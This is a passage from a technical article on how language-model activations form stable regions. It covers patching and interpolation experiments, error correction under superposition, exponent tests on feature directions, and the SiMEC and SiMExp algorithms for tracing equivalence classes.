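$$\frac{d(\alpha)}{d(1)}$$

which is 0 at $A$ and 1 at $B$. If the output changed at a constant rate in a constant direction, the plot would be a straight diagonal line.

In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve between the first section's two prompts about a house, which end in "very" and "in", was flat, jumped sharply, then flattened again. The difference between the logits of the two top predictions, "quiet" and "a", followed a similar curve, so the jump coincided with a change in the model's prediction. Two other pairs, one ending in "he was" and "he had" and the other in "call her" and "call him", gave the same shape. By contrast, the curve was almost straight between "She opened the dusty book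 and a cloud of mist" and the version ending in "dust", and between "admired the breathtaking" and "admired the spectacular".

Janiak and colleagues also sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, because a few hand-picked pairs can't show that jumps are common. They tested Qwen2 and OLMo models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The median curve was steeper in the middle for larger models. It also became steeper during training, starting from an almost straight line in models with random parameters. The curve for the smaller OLMo model stopped changing earlier in training than the curve for the larger one.

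These 1,000 pairs consist of unrelated passages, whereas the prompts in each hand-picked pair differ only in their last token. For a hand-picked pair, patching in $B$ exactly reproduces a run on the second prompt, because all the earlier positions hold the same vectors. For unrelated passages, it produces a hybrid in which the last position holds an activation from the second passage while attention still draws on the first. The end of the curve then doesn't correspond to any real text, and the flat stretch before it may not be a region that real text would reach.

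To measure sharpness, the researchers took the largest slope of each curve. The average slope is always 1, because the curve rises from 0 to 1 as $\alpha$ does. At a slope of 10, the whole change would take only a tenth of the line. A higher median sharpness could mean that more of the lines cross a boundary, or that the boundaries have become narrower. It could also mean that the activations are further apart, since a boundary of fixed width then takes up less of the line.

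Pictures of flat slices through the space suggest that boundaries become narrower during training. Janiak and colleagues took the plane through three activations of OLMo-7B and coloured each point by how close the model's output there was to its outputs at those three activations. The colours blended smoothly before training, but after 2.75 trillion tokens the slices contained patches of solid colour with sharp borders. In a few slices, regions also seemed to split in two during training, which would add boundaries.

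The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and didn't explain the exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by rotating activations after an early layer and measuring the change at the second-to-last layer. They also found plateaus in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The earlier exception may have been specific to one version of Gemma or to the use of interpolation.

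Janiak and colleagues' curves locate the boundaries of stable regions along particular lines, but a region can extend much further in other directions. They did not directly estimate the size or number of these regions.

### What a straight curve can't show

Janiak and colleagues interpret a flat curve with a jump as a line between two stable regions, and a straight curve as a line within one. But a straight curve doesn't show that two vectors belong to the same region. That depends on the size of the change, which is lost when dividing by $d(1)$ makes every curve end at 1.

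The Jacobian shows how general the problem is. If $A$ and $B$ are close together, the output moves by approximately $\alpha J(B - A)$, so

$$\frac{d(\alpha)}{d(1)} \approx \frac{\alpha \, \|J(B - A)\|}{\|J(B - A)\|} = \alpha$$

The Jacobian cancels out, so any two activations that are close enough give a straight line, whether the output between them barely changes or changes very quickly.

Suppose the output is a single number that rises from 0 to 4 over the first 40% of a line, from 4 to 96 over the next 20%, and from 96 to 100 over the last 40%. Two activations on the first plateau, at 10% and 20% of the way along, have outputs that differ by 1. Two activations in the middle of the boundary, at 45% and 55%, are equally far apart, but their outputs differ by 46. Both pairs give exactly the same relative curve, a straight diagonal.

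Conversely, a sharp jump in a curve can be mistaken for a boundary between regions. The outputs at the curve's two ends may be almost the same, in which case both ends belong to one region at any realistic tolerance.

*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that Llama 3's output shifted smoothly between "yes" and "no" as an inserted vector moved from the token vector for "apples" to the one for "bananas". The two ends produced opposite answers, so a gradual change in output isn't evidence that the ends have the same effect.

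Closeness may also explain a larger pattern in Qwen2-0.5B. Janiak and colleagues found that pairs of book passages with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, such as "the", "they" or a comma, while pairs with a maximum slope above 10 had different last tokens. Two activations with the same last token start from the same token vector, and only one layer has updated them, so they are probably still close together. If so, their curves would be nearly straight wherever the boundaries were.

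"Mist" and "dust" may still share a region. To find out, an experimenter would have to compare $d(1)$ itself, or the KL divergence between the two predictions, with a stated tolerance. In larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar pairs looked more alike. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, pairs that share a region in a small model may lie in different regions in a larger one.

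The output can change even along a flat stretch of the curve, because $d(\alpha)$ measures only its distance from the output for $A$. If the output for $A$ is (0, 0), the outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both at distance 1 from it but 1.41 apart, so the curve could stay flat while the output moved from one to the other. Measuring the distance from the output for $B$ as well reduces this problem. If that distance is close to zero along the second flat stretch, the output there is almost constant.

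### How the layers build a plateau

In 2025, researchers traced how plateaus form inside GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They used pairs of prompts such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and moved between the two activations along an arc so that the vectors in between didn't become unusually short. They also measured the distance from both ends. If $x$ is the vector at a later layer, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the vectors there for the two prompts, the measure is

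$$\frac{\|x - x_A\|}{\|x - x_A\| + \|x - x_B\|}$$

They calculated this at every layer after the patch, not only at the final output. The curve started out nearly straight, and each layer flattened its ends and steepened its middle a little. When they patched at a later layer and still measured at the last one, the jump was less sharp. When they kept the number of layers between patching and measuring fixed, both early and late layers sharpened the curve, early ones somewhat more. Janiak and colleagues saw a similar effect in Qwen2-1.5B, where patching after the seventh layer instead of the first gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump.

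A short calculation shows how many weak effects can produce a sharp step. Let $t$ be a vector's position on the line from $A$ (0) to $B$ (1), and suppose that every layer adds a small update:

$$t_{\text{new}} = t + 0.4\, t(1 - t)(2t - 1)$$

The update is negative below 0.5 and positive above it, so each layer moves the vector slightly towards the nearer end. Applying the same layer repeatedly gives these positions:

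| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.162 | 0.044 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 0.40 | 0.381 | 0.269 | 0.088 | 0.001 |
| 0.48 | 0.476 | 0.450 | 0.379 | 0.059 |
| 0.52 | 0.524 | 0.550 | 0.621 | 0.941 |
| 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.731 | 0.912 | 0.999 |

One layer moves points along the line only slightly, but after 20 layers, every point that started below 0.40 is within 0.001 of $A$, and the stretch between 0.48 and 0.52 has grown from 4% of the line to 88%. Each layer has a slope of 1.2 at the midpoint and 0.6 at either end. By the chain rule, the slopes of successive layers multiply, giving $1.2^{20} \approx 38$ at the midpoint and $0.6^{20} \approx 0.00004$ at the ends. Real layers differ from one another and act on whole vectors, but their effects can multiply in the same way.

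To find out which part of a layer produces the plateaus, the researchers froze one kind of block at a time. In each layer, they replaced the block's output with its average over all the points between the two prompts. Freezing the attention blocks had little effect on the curves, but freezing the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus completely.

A frozen block adds the same vector at every point, so it can't change the curve's shape. With all the feed-forward blocks frozen, only attention could have produced a plateau. It could have done so because the softmax turns a steadily rising attention score into a weight that stays near 0, climbs and then levels off near 1, but no plateau appeared in this model. When attention was frozen instead, the plateaus remained, so variation in the feed-forward blocks is enough to produce them.

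Normalisation was another possible explanation for the plateaus. The straight line between two activations passes closer to the origin in the middle, so a normalised vector turns faster there. But for two perpendicular vectors of equal length, a single normalisation produces a relative curve with a maximum slope of only about 1.3, while some of Janiak and colleagues' curves have slopes above 10. The researchers also repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large in which a linear operation replaces LayerNorm, and the curves were almost identical. This version was an ordinary GPT-2 Large that was trained further after the replacement, so the result shows that plateaus can persist without LayerNorm, but not that they would develop in a model that never had it.

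If feed-forward blocks create the boundaries, their Jacobians should be large there. The researchers calculated the Jacobian of every feed-forward block at each point along the arc and measured its size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This size peaked where the output changed fastest, and the peak was wide in early layers and narrow in late ones. Some of this narrowing follows from the mechanism itself, as in the table, where few vectors remain near 0.5 after many layers. The measure also averages over all input directions, so it may not match the sensitivity along the path.

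Larger and newer models also show the effect of several layers acting together. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* describes tests on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B that rotated an activation through a full circle and measured how fast a later vector changed with the angle. Within a single layer, this speed was low around real activations and peaked about 90° away on either side. But it was also low around artificial activations with the same mean and covariance, so one layer didn't distinguish real activations from artificial ones.

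Real and artificial activations gave different results when the circle passed through two activations and the vectors went through several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama. Between two real activations, the speed rose to a peak, which the paper calls a velocity barrier, and then fell. Two artificial activations usually shared one slow stretch with no peak between them. The researchers then tested whether the barrier's height alone could identify real pairs. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair in 94% to almost 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and the kind of artificial activation.

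This comparison is more demanding than the one in GPT-2 Small, and makes it less likely that plateaus are peculiar to one old model. But it measures vectors in the middle of the model, so it doesn't give the size of a region in terms of next-token predictions.

### Stable regions compared with polytopes

Hundreds or thousands of gates usually change sign along a line that crosses one stable-region boundary, which suggests that stable regions are far larger than polytopes. Janiak and colleagues obtained this count in Qwen2-0.5B by counting the last-layer gates whose signs differed between the two ends of the line.

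If 1,000 gates change sign one after another along a line between two stable regions, the line passes through 1,001 polytopes, or about 500 per region. The true number is probably much higher. The last layer has 4,864 gates at each position, but a vector that enters after the first layer passes through 23 layers, with 111,872 gates in total. The count also misses any gate that changes sign and then changes back. For these reasons, Janiak and colleagues call the count a weak lower bound.

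The number of regions on the line is less certain than the number of gates because it comes from the shape of the relative curves. A boundary can be missing from a curve if the outputs on both sides are equally far from the output for $A$. But a few missed boundaries would make little difference compared with hundreds or thousands of sign changes.

A vector can cross so many polytopes with little effect on the output because neighbouring polytopes are similar. Black and colleagues describe each polytope by a code with one digit per neuron, 1 for on and 0 for off. The codes of neighbouring polytopes differ in a single digit, so the network applies nearly the same formula in both. The output also doesn't jump at the border, because a neuron that is just switching on contributes almost nothing.

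Polytope borders aren't spread evenly, however. In the GPT-2 Large experiments with frozen blocks, the researchers also counted how many neurons switched on or off at each step between two prompts, relative to how far the block's input had moved. This density rose moderately at the plateau boundary in most layers, but not for a pair of prompts with a nearly straight curve. Black and colleagues found a related pattern in the image classifier InceptionV1, where borders were slightly denser between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. The difference was larger in later layers and absent before training.

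A stable-region boundary seems to be a zone where many neurons switch within a short distance, rather than the border of a single polytope. The number of polytopes a line crosses is a poor predictor of how many different outputs the model produces along it.

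## Why some directions leave a region sooner than others

Rotating an activation by the same angle can move it out of a stable region in one direction but leave it well inside in another. One explanation uses features, the concepts a model represents, such as whether a text is in French. Many researchers assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the features present in the text. If the layers suppress noise but respond to features, a step along one feature direction should change the output more than an equally long step that changes many features slightly.

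### Interference and error correction

A space with 896 dimensions has room for only 896 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition means using nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. The drawback is that the features interfere with each other. A later layer can measure a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, which gives the exact strength if all the other features' directions are perpendicular to it. But two random directions in 896 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.033, so each additional active feature of strength 1 shifts the measurement by about that much. With 20 such features, the total error is typically about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.033 = 0.15$.

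Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied what happens when a network computes with such measurements. One of their basic operations is AND, which gives 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. For exact values of 0 and 1, a single neuron can compute it:

$$\text{AND}(t_1, t_2) = \max(0,\; t_1 + t_2 - 1)$$

If only the first feature is present, the result of the AND should be 0. With an error of 0.15 on each measurement, the inputs are 1.15 and 0.15, and the result is 0.3. The error has doubled, and a second AND can double it again to 0.6. After a few layers, the noise can be as large as the signal.

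Hänni and colleagues' remedy is to insert extra layers that divide the interference by a large factor. They prove that a network which alternates between computing and correcting can carry out long calculations on more features than it has dimensions. A simple function with a similar effect is

$$g(t) = \max(0,\; 2t - 0.5) - \max(0,\; 2t - 1.5)$$

It returns 0 for every $t$ below 0.25 and 1 for every $t$ above 0.75. It therefore turns 1.15 and 0.15 back into 1 and 0, and the AND gives the right answer.

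A function like this also produces stable regions. A step of length 0.2 along the direction of an absent feature has no effect, because $g(0.2) = 0$, but a step of length 0.4 does, because $g(0.4) = 0.3$. A step of length 0.4 that points equally along four perpendicular feature directions adds only 0.2 to each measurement, so $g$ stays at 0 for all four. A step along a single feature direction therefore leaves the region sooner than a step along a mixture.

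With the same function, the jump between two activations would fall near the middle of the line joining them. If the two share no features, a point 40% of the way along has the first activation's features at strength 0.6 and the second's at 0.4. The function $g$ changes only between 0.25 and 0.75, so the output changes only in the middle half of the line. In GPT-2 Small, Giglemiani and colleagues usually found the fastest change between 30% and 70% of the way along. This is consistent with $g$, but any mechanism that is symmetric between the two ends would also centre the jump.

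The theorem shows that correction is enough to keep errors small, but it doesn't show that every network needs correction. It also assumes that each feature is either present or absent, that few are present at once, and that the network is very large. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove bounds for similar calculations in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* and acknowledge that their simplifications don't fully capture the continuous nature of modern models. Hänni and colleagues describe the plateaus in GPT-2 as only weak evidence for error correction.

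### Early tests and a better baseline

Heimersheim and Mendel designed their GPT-2 experiments to test two predictions of this theory. The first is that small changes to a real activation should barely affect the output, which is the plateau result from the previous section. The second is that moving along a feature direction should change the output sooner than moving in a random direction. They had no list of feature directions, so they moved from one real activation toward another, a direction that should combine a limited number of features. The output did change sooner along these directions than when they moved toward random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

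Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from an activation $x$ to a target $y$ is $y - x$, so a step along it also removes part of $x$. If $x$ and $y$ are perpendicular and equally long, a step of length 10 shortens the component along $x$ by 7.1. The output may change because the step removes original information rather than because it adds a new feature.

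To avoid this, Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two other activations, $y_1 - y_2$, which doesn't contain $x$. They tested about 2 million tokens after the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small and measured the average KL divergence. The gap between real and random directions almost vanished. They concluded that the subtraction of $x$ had probably influenced the earlier result. However, the random directions in that comparison had contained the same subtraction, so it's unclear why it would have affected the real ones differently.

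Directions between random points with the same covariance as real activations changed the output more than directions drawn evenly from the whole space. Some of a direction's effect therefore depends on how much real activations vary along it, whether or not the direction belongs to a feature.

### Candidate features from sparse autoencoders

A difference between two activations mixes many features, so a better test needs directions for single ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that proposes such directions. It approximates each activation as

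$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed vector, the $d_i$ are learned directions, and the $z_i$ are their strengths in this activation. There are usually many more directions than dimensions, but most strengths are zero. Training balances the accuracy of the approximation against the use of too many components at once. People can often describe the texts in which a component is active, but this doesn't show that the model uses its direction. SAEs trained on transformers with random parameters can score about as well on automated tests of interpretability.

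Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along SAE directions that weren't active in the surrounding text. On average, these directions affected the output more than directions chosen uniformly at random. Directions from some SAEs, but not others, also had larger effects than the improved random baseline. Effects were larger for SAEs that use fewer components per activation. The researchers were surprised that end-to-end SAEs, which are also trained to preserve the model's predictions, didn't produce more influential directions than ordinary SAEs.

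Giglemiani and colleagues tested whole combinations of SAE directions. They took the components of a real activation and replaced each one with another that is active about equally often, keeping its strength. In a more elaborate version, they also matched the cosine similarities between the strongest component and the others. They then moved real activations towards these artificial targets and recorded where the output changed fastest:

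| Target | Distance moved | Share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| SAE components with matched similarities | 21.7 | 56% |
| SAE components with matched frequencies | 24.8 | 57% |
| Random SAE components | 25.7 | 55% |
| Random point | 26.2 | 65% |

Judged by the distance travelled before the jump, the elaborate targets behaved most like real activations, and the researchers concluded that an activation is more than an arbitrary bag of SAE components. But the elaborate targets also lay closer to the starting point. When the distance to the jump is measured as a fraction of the distance to the target, it was almost the same for all three kinds of SAE target, so the relations between components may matter less than the raw distances suggest. All these directions also include the subtraction that Lee and Heimersheim objected to.

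*Finding features in transformers*, a post that preceded the 2026 study described below, uses contrastive directions instead. To build one, the researchers wrote 30 pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as English and Mandarin versions of the same sentence, and subtracted the average activation for one version from the average for the other. In Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, rotating an activation towards a contrastive direction changed the output at much smaller angles than rotating it towards a random direction. Most SAE directions behaved like random ones. In Qwen3, the change in the model's internal vectors coincided with a visible change in its text, with about 80% of the generated tokens in Mandarin after a rotation of about 20° towards the Mandarin direction.

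### Comparing two directions with their mixtures

High sensitivity alone is weak evidence for error correction, because even a network without thresholds responds more strongly in some directions than in others. The theory predicts more specifically that a feature direction leaves the region sooner than mixtures of feature directions do. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in June 2026 with the length-preserving rotation described in the previous section. Another advantage of this rotation is that it keeps the same share of the original activation whichever direction it turns toward (87% for a 30° rotation).

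The researchers took two directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, made them perpendicular to each other and to the activation, and mixed them:

$$d(\varphi) = \cos\varphi \; d_1 + \sin\varphi \; d_2$$

A mixing angle $\varphi$ of 0° gives the first direction, 90° gives the second, and 45° gives an equal mixture. For each mixture they measured the plateau-breaking angle, as defined in the previous section. They then looked for the exponent $p$ that best fits

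$$\left(\frac{s\,\cos\varphi}{s_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{s\,\sin\varphi}{s_2}\right)^p = 1$$

where $s$ is the sine of the mixture's breaking angle, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sines for the two directions alone. Plotting the two terms in brackets against each other gives a curve called a superellipse. It is part of a circle for $p = 2$, bulges outwards for larger exponents, and approaches a square as $p$ goes to infinity. The formula divides by each direction's own breaking angle, so $p$ doesn't measure how sensitive the two directions are. It measures how their mixtures compare with them.

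Suppose both directions have the same breaking angle, so that $s_2 = s_1$. For an equal mixture, the sine and cosine of $\varphi$ are both $1/\sqrt{2}$, and the formula becomes

$$2\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}\,s_1}\right)^p = 1 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{s}{s_1} = 2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

With $p = 2$ the ratio is 1, so the mixture leaves the region at the same angle as either direction alone. If each direction alone leaves at 30°, the mixture leaves at 32° with $p = 2.4$, where the ratio is 1.06, and at 45° with an infinite exponent, where the ratio is 1.41. An infinite exponent means that each feature has its own sharp threshold, regardless of how much the other features change.

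Error correction for features in superposition also needs an exponent $p$ above 2. When $p$ is 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares, which can always be rewritten using at most as many perpendicular axes as the space has dimensions, so it can't favour a larger number of feature directions over all their mixtures.

### Exponents for features and controls

The main experiments used the Gemma-2-9B setup from the previous section. The researchers rotated the activation at the last position of 30 five-token passages from the web, measured the straight-line distance the later vector moved, and took the median over the passages. They used 33 contrastive directions: 14 for concepts such as gender, wealth and tense, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. They kept only the 318 pairs with a cosine similarity between −0.1 and 0.1, because making two overlapping directions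 perpendicular would distort them.

They also tested the 33 most active directions from an SAE, and directions from MELBO, which searches for the directions that change a later layer most. They used three kinds of control. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. Random directions are drawn uniformly from the whole space. Random-difference directions are averages of 30 differences between activations, like contrastive directions, but the prompts in each pair have no concept in common.

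| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% confidence interval | Larger sine for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The last column applies the equal-mixture formula to the mean exponent. The most informative comparison is between contrastive and random-difference directions, because they differ mainly in whether the prompts share a concept. Their intervals are far apart. The MELBO result is less certain, since its interval almost reaches 2.

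The contrastive result held in the five other models listed in the previous section. It also held when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the passages or the measure of the output, including KL divergence. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. The SAE result comes only from Gemma.

An SAE exponent of 2.28 is compatible with the earlier finding that SAE directions behave like random ones. That finding concerned how soon a direction leaves the region, which the exponent factors out. A direction can leave the region no sooner than average and still leave sooner than its mixtures with similar directions. The two experiments also chose their SAE directions differently.

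If the exponent reflects features, it should fall as a direction turns away from a feature. The researchers took the directions given by 40 contrastive pairs and gradually rotated each towards a random direction. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

A language model's true features are unknown, so the researchers repeated this test in a toy network that removes noise from its input. The input has one coordinate per feature. Two coordinates are 1 and the rest are 0, with random noise on all of them. The network has 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, and each neuron applies the function $\tanh^3(t)$. This function suppresses small values much more than large ones, turning 0.1 into 0.001 but 1 into 0.44.

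The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features, but fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with them. In an example with 8,192 features, steps along two single features had to be 4.1 to 4.3 long to change the output past the threshold. Steps along an equal mixture of the two had to be 4.7 long, and steps in random directions had to be 5.9 long.

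The values for language models could therefore arise because the contrastive directions imperfectly match features with a higher exponent, or because the features themselves have an exponent of about 2.4. The toy network can't settle this because its noise suppression was built in. Its connections were fixed at random, and only two scaling factors were tuned. It does show that the method detects error correction where it exists.

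### Explanations that don't need superposition

Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the paper by Hänni and colleagues, argued in a reply to Heimersheim and Mendel's post that their results would follow even without superposition. A model that works well has to give similar outputs for similar prompts. For example, its answer to a multiple-choice question shouldn't depend much on which worked examples come before the question. The output should therefore be stable around real activations, but training doesn't require it to be stable around vectors that no text produces. If later layers read information along particular directions, a small random step hardly changes what they read, because the step is nearly perpendicular to all of those directions.

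Heimersheim answered that this explains why a model should have plateaus but not how it produces them. Some mechanism, such as neurons that respond only above a threshold, still has to stop a small change from growing. He also reported that the difference between real and random directions disappeared when he inserted the vectors at the twelfth layer instead of the second, so the final conversion to probabilities can't be its cause. The two accounts are compatible, because Chan's describes what training rewards and error correction is one way for the layers to achieve it. The later finding that feed-forward blocks build the plateaus in GPT-2 Large fits both accounts.

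Exponents above 2 are harder to explain by linear reading alone. If the output depended only on the combined size of several linear measurements, the exponent would average about 2. Thresholds on individual directions would raise it, but they don't require superposition. A network with one perpendicular direction per feature that applied the function $g$ to each would also give exponents above 2. Gemma-2-9B has far more than 33 dimensions, so it could represent all the tested contrastive concepts without superposition. A set of favoured directions that outnumbers the dimensions would be stronger evidence of superposition.

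A tilted ellipse could also produce an exponent above 2 in an individual pair. Two perpendicular directions at an early layer can have partly opposite effects on the output. Let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity between their effects. If the response has no thresholds, an equal mixture needs a step $1/\sqrt{1+\rho}$ times as long as either direction alone to leave the region. With $\rho = -0.11$ this factor is 1.06, the same as for $p = 2.4$. Reversing one of the directions would make $\rho$ positive, and the mixture would then leave the region sooner.

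Error correction, by contrast, predicts that both $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 - d_2$ leave the region later. The published fits cover only mixing angles from 0° to 90°, so they test only the prediction for $d_1 + d_2$. The controls average close to 2, which suggests that tilts largely cancel over many random pairs. To explain the whole result, tilts would have to lean the same way in most contrastive pairs. Measuring the reversed mixtures would rule this out directly.

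Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two more alternatives. One is that training may make the model robust in general, so that each real activation lies in a broad basin where the layers pull nearby vectors inwards. Plateaus then wouldn't be a sign of error correction. General robustness explains the plateaus well, but it doesn't by itself predict that single-concept directions leave a region sooner than mixtures. They argue that their exponents would still show that the network treats the candidate directions differently from the controls.

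The second alternative is that the layers pull vectors back towards the thin, curved set on which real activations lie. A contrastive direction leads from one group of real activations towards another, so a step along it may stay close to this set, while a step along a mixture of directions may leave the set and the layers may partly undo it. Feature directions then needn't be the same everywhere in the space. This explanation could account for both the plateaus and the exponents. A test could compare combinations that are common in text, such as French and the past tense, with combinations that hardly ever occur. If the explanation is right, mixtures for the common combinations should have a shorter delay.

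Layers also correct one another in ways that may be unrelated to interference. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2025) reports such corrections between neighbouring layers in five of seven major families of open models, most strongly on punctuation and numbers. It suggests that one layer produces several candidate features and the next filters out the inappropriate ones. Evidence of correction is therefore not enough to show that a model is correcting noise from superposition.

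### Searching for features with the exponent

If features have exponents above 2, a search for directions with high exponents might find them without labelled prompts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments, but the high-exponent directions they found didn't otherwise behave like features. They now regard an exponent above 2 as necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

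A later test raises doubts about whether it is necessary. The J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses the averaged Jacobians described in the first section to assign each token a direction inside the model. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* describes applying the exponent method to 100 pairs of these directions, all for Chinese words, in the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B. By this measure, the directions weren't features. For English, it was hard even to find pairs close enough to perpendicular.

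Other evidence suggests that the model does use J-lens directions. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the paper's core claims in the same Qwen model, and calls the J-lens a useful way to reach the intermediate results that the model stores. Ferreira da Silva became less confident in both the J-lens and the exponent method. The two methods may also measure different properties. A direction can carry information that later layers use even if the model has no separate threshold for it, and a step along such a direction would leave the region no sooner than a step along a mixture.

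## Tracing a region with the model's derivatives

The experiments so far moved an activation in a chosen direction and measured when the output changed. With the Jacobian, an experimenter can instead calculate which directions leave the output unchanged and move along them. Repeating the calculation at each new point traces a path through an equivalence region, and the path may lead far from the starting vector.

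### The pullback metric

A small step $\delta$ from an input $x$ changes the output by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian at $x$. The squared distance that the output moves is therefore

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2 \approx (J\delta)^\top (J\delta) = \delta^\top (J^\top J)\, \delta$$

The matrix $g = J^\top J$ is the pullback metric. It measures the distance between two inputs only by how much the output changes from one to the other.

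If $v$ is an eigenvector of $g$ with length 1 and eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $\|Jv\|^2 = v^\top g v = \lambda$, so a small step along $v$ moves the output $\sqrt{\lambda}$ times as far as it moves the input. If $\lambda$ is zero, then $Jv$ is zero and $v$ is a null direction. A small step along it doesn't change the output to first order, but can still change it by an amount that grows with the square of the step.

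In the toy model, the next-token distribution depends only on $h_1^2 - 2h_2$. At (2, 1) the Jacobian of this quantity is $(4, -2)$, so

$$g = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & -8 \\ -8 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 20 and 0. The null direction is (1, 2), which explains why the step (0.1, 0.2) in the first section hardly changed the probabilities.

This version of the metric measures straight-line distance between outputs. To measure KL divergence between next-token distributions instead, we insert a matrix in the middle:

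$$g = J^\top H J, \qquad H = \text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits and $p$ is the next-token distribution. The result is the Fisher information matrix from the section on exact sameness.

### The SiMEC and SiMExp algorithms

Benfenati and colleagues use null directions to explore the input space of transformers. The theory comes from *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022). Its companion, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021), tested the algorithms on small networks, including some that learned functions of two variables.

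The theory measures a curve $\gamma$ through input space by how far the output travels along it:

$$\text{length}(\gamma) = \int \sqrt{\dot\gamma(s)^\top g\; \dot\gamma(s)}\; ds$$

A curve's length is zero exactly when the output stays constant along it. Benfenati and colleagues define an equivalence class as a set of all inputs connected to one another by curves of length zero. For example, the lines $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ are separate classes of the function $f(x, y) = x^2$, even though the output is 1 on both, because any path between them crosses $x = 0$, where the output is 0.

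SiMEC, short for Singular Metric Equivalence Class, follows a curve of constant output in short straight steps:

1. Choose the network, the number of steps $K$ and the starting input $p_0$.
2. At the current point $p_k$, find the metric on the output space. For straight-line distance this is the identity matrix.
3. Calculate the pullback metric $g$ at $p_k$.
4. Find the eigenvectors of $g$ and keep those with eigenvalue zero.
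5. Pick one of them, $v$, at random.
6. Set the step length to $\delta = 1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue.
7. Move to $p_{k+1} = p_k + \delta v$ and go back to line 2, until $K$ steps are complete.
8. Store the visited points if they will be useful later, and move the result to the nearest feasible point, such as one within the range of ordinary embeddings.

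SiMExp (Singular Metric Exploration) is used to leave the equivalence class. It chooses from the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues and takes steps twice as long, $2/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$. Both algorithms allow the experimenter to update some tokens' vectors and hold the others fixed.

The function $f(x, y) = x^2 + y^2$ shows what a step does. The class of (1, 0) is the circle of radius 1. The Jacobian there is (2, 0), so

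$$g = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the null direction is (0, 1). SiMEC's default step is $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$, which leads to (1, 0.5) and raises $f$ from 1 to 1.25. A step of 0.05 raises it to only 1.0025. Ten steps of 0.05 cover the same distance as the default step but raise $f$ to just 1.025, so short steps follow the circle more closely at the price of more calculations.

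From the same point, SiMExp takes a step of 1 along (1, 0) or in the opposite direction, arriving either at (2, 0), where $f$ is 4, or at the origin, where $f$ is 0. At the origin the Jacobian is zero, so computing the next step length would require dividing by zero. The theory excludes such points by assuming that the Jacobian has full rank everywhere. Benfenati and colleagues argue that transformers fit the theory because their components are smooth, but $x^2 + y^2$ is also smooth, so smoothness doesn't guarantee full rank.

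### Experiments on hate speech and handwritten digits

For text, Benfenati and colleagues used a version of BERT (a 2018 language model) that classifies sentences as hate speech or not. They ran both algorithms for 1,000 steps on eight sentences written by ChatGPT.

The resulting vectors match no token, so the researchers decoded them. They first limited the vectors' values to the range of ordinary embeddings, then passed the vectors to a BERT model trained to fill in missing words. They took the five highest-scoring tokens for each updated position, put them into the original sentence, and classified the five new sentences.

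SiMEC is meant to preserve the output, but some of the sentences decoded from its vectors changed class. Among sentences that changed class, the score for the original class stayed roughly constant with SiMEC and tended to be lower with SiMExp, which is the expected difference between the two algorithms. However, capping and decoding also change the vectors, and the plots show scores only for the decoded sentences, so a changed class could come from the decoding or from SiMEC leaving the region. In a similar test on a BERT model that fills in missing words, SiMExp did not lower the original prediction's score in sentences that kept that prediction.

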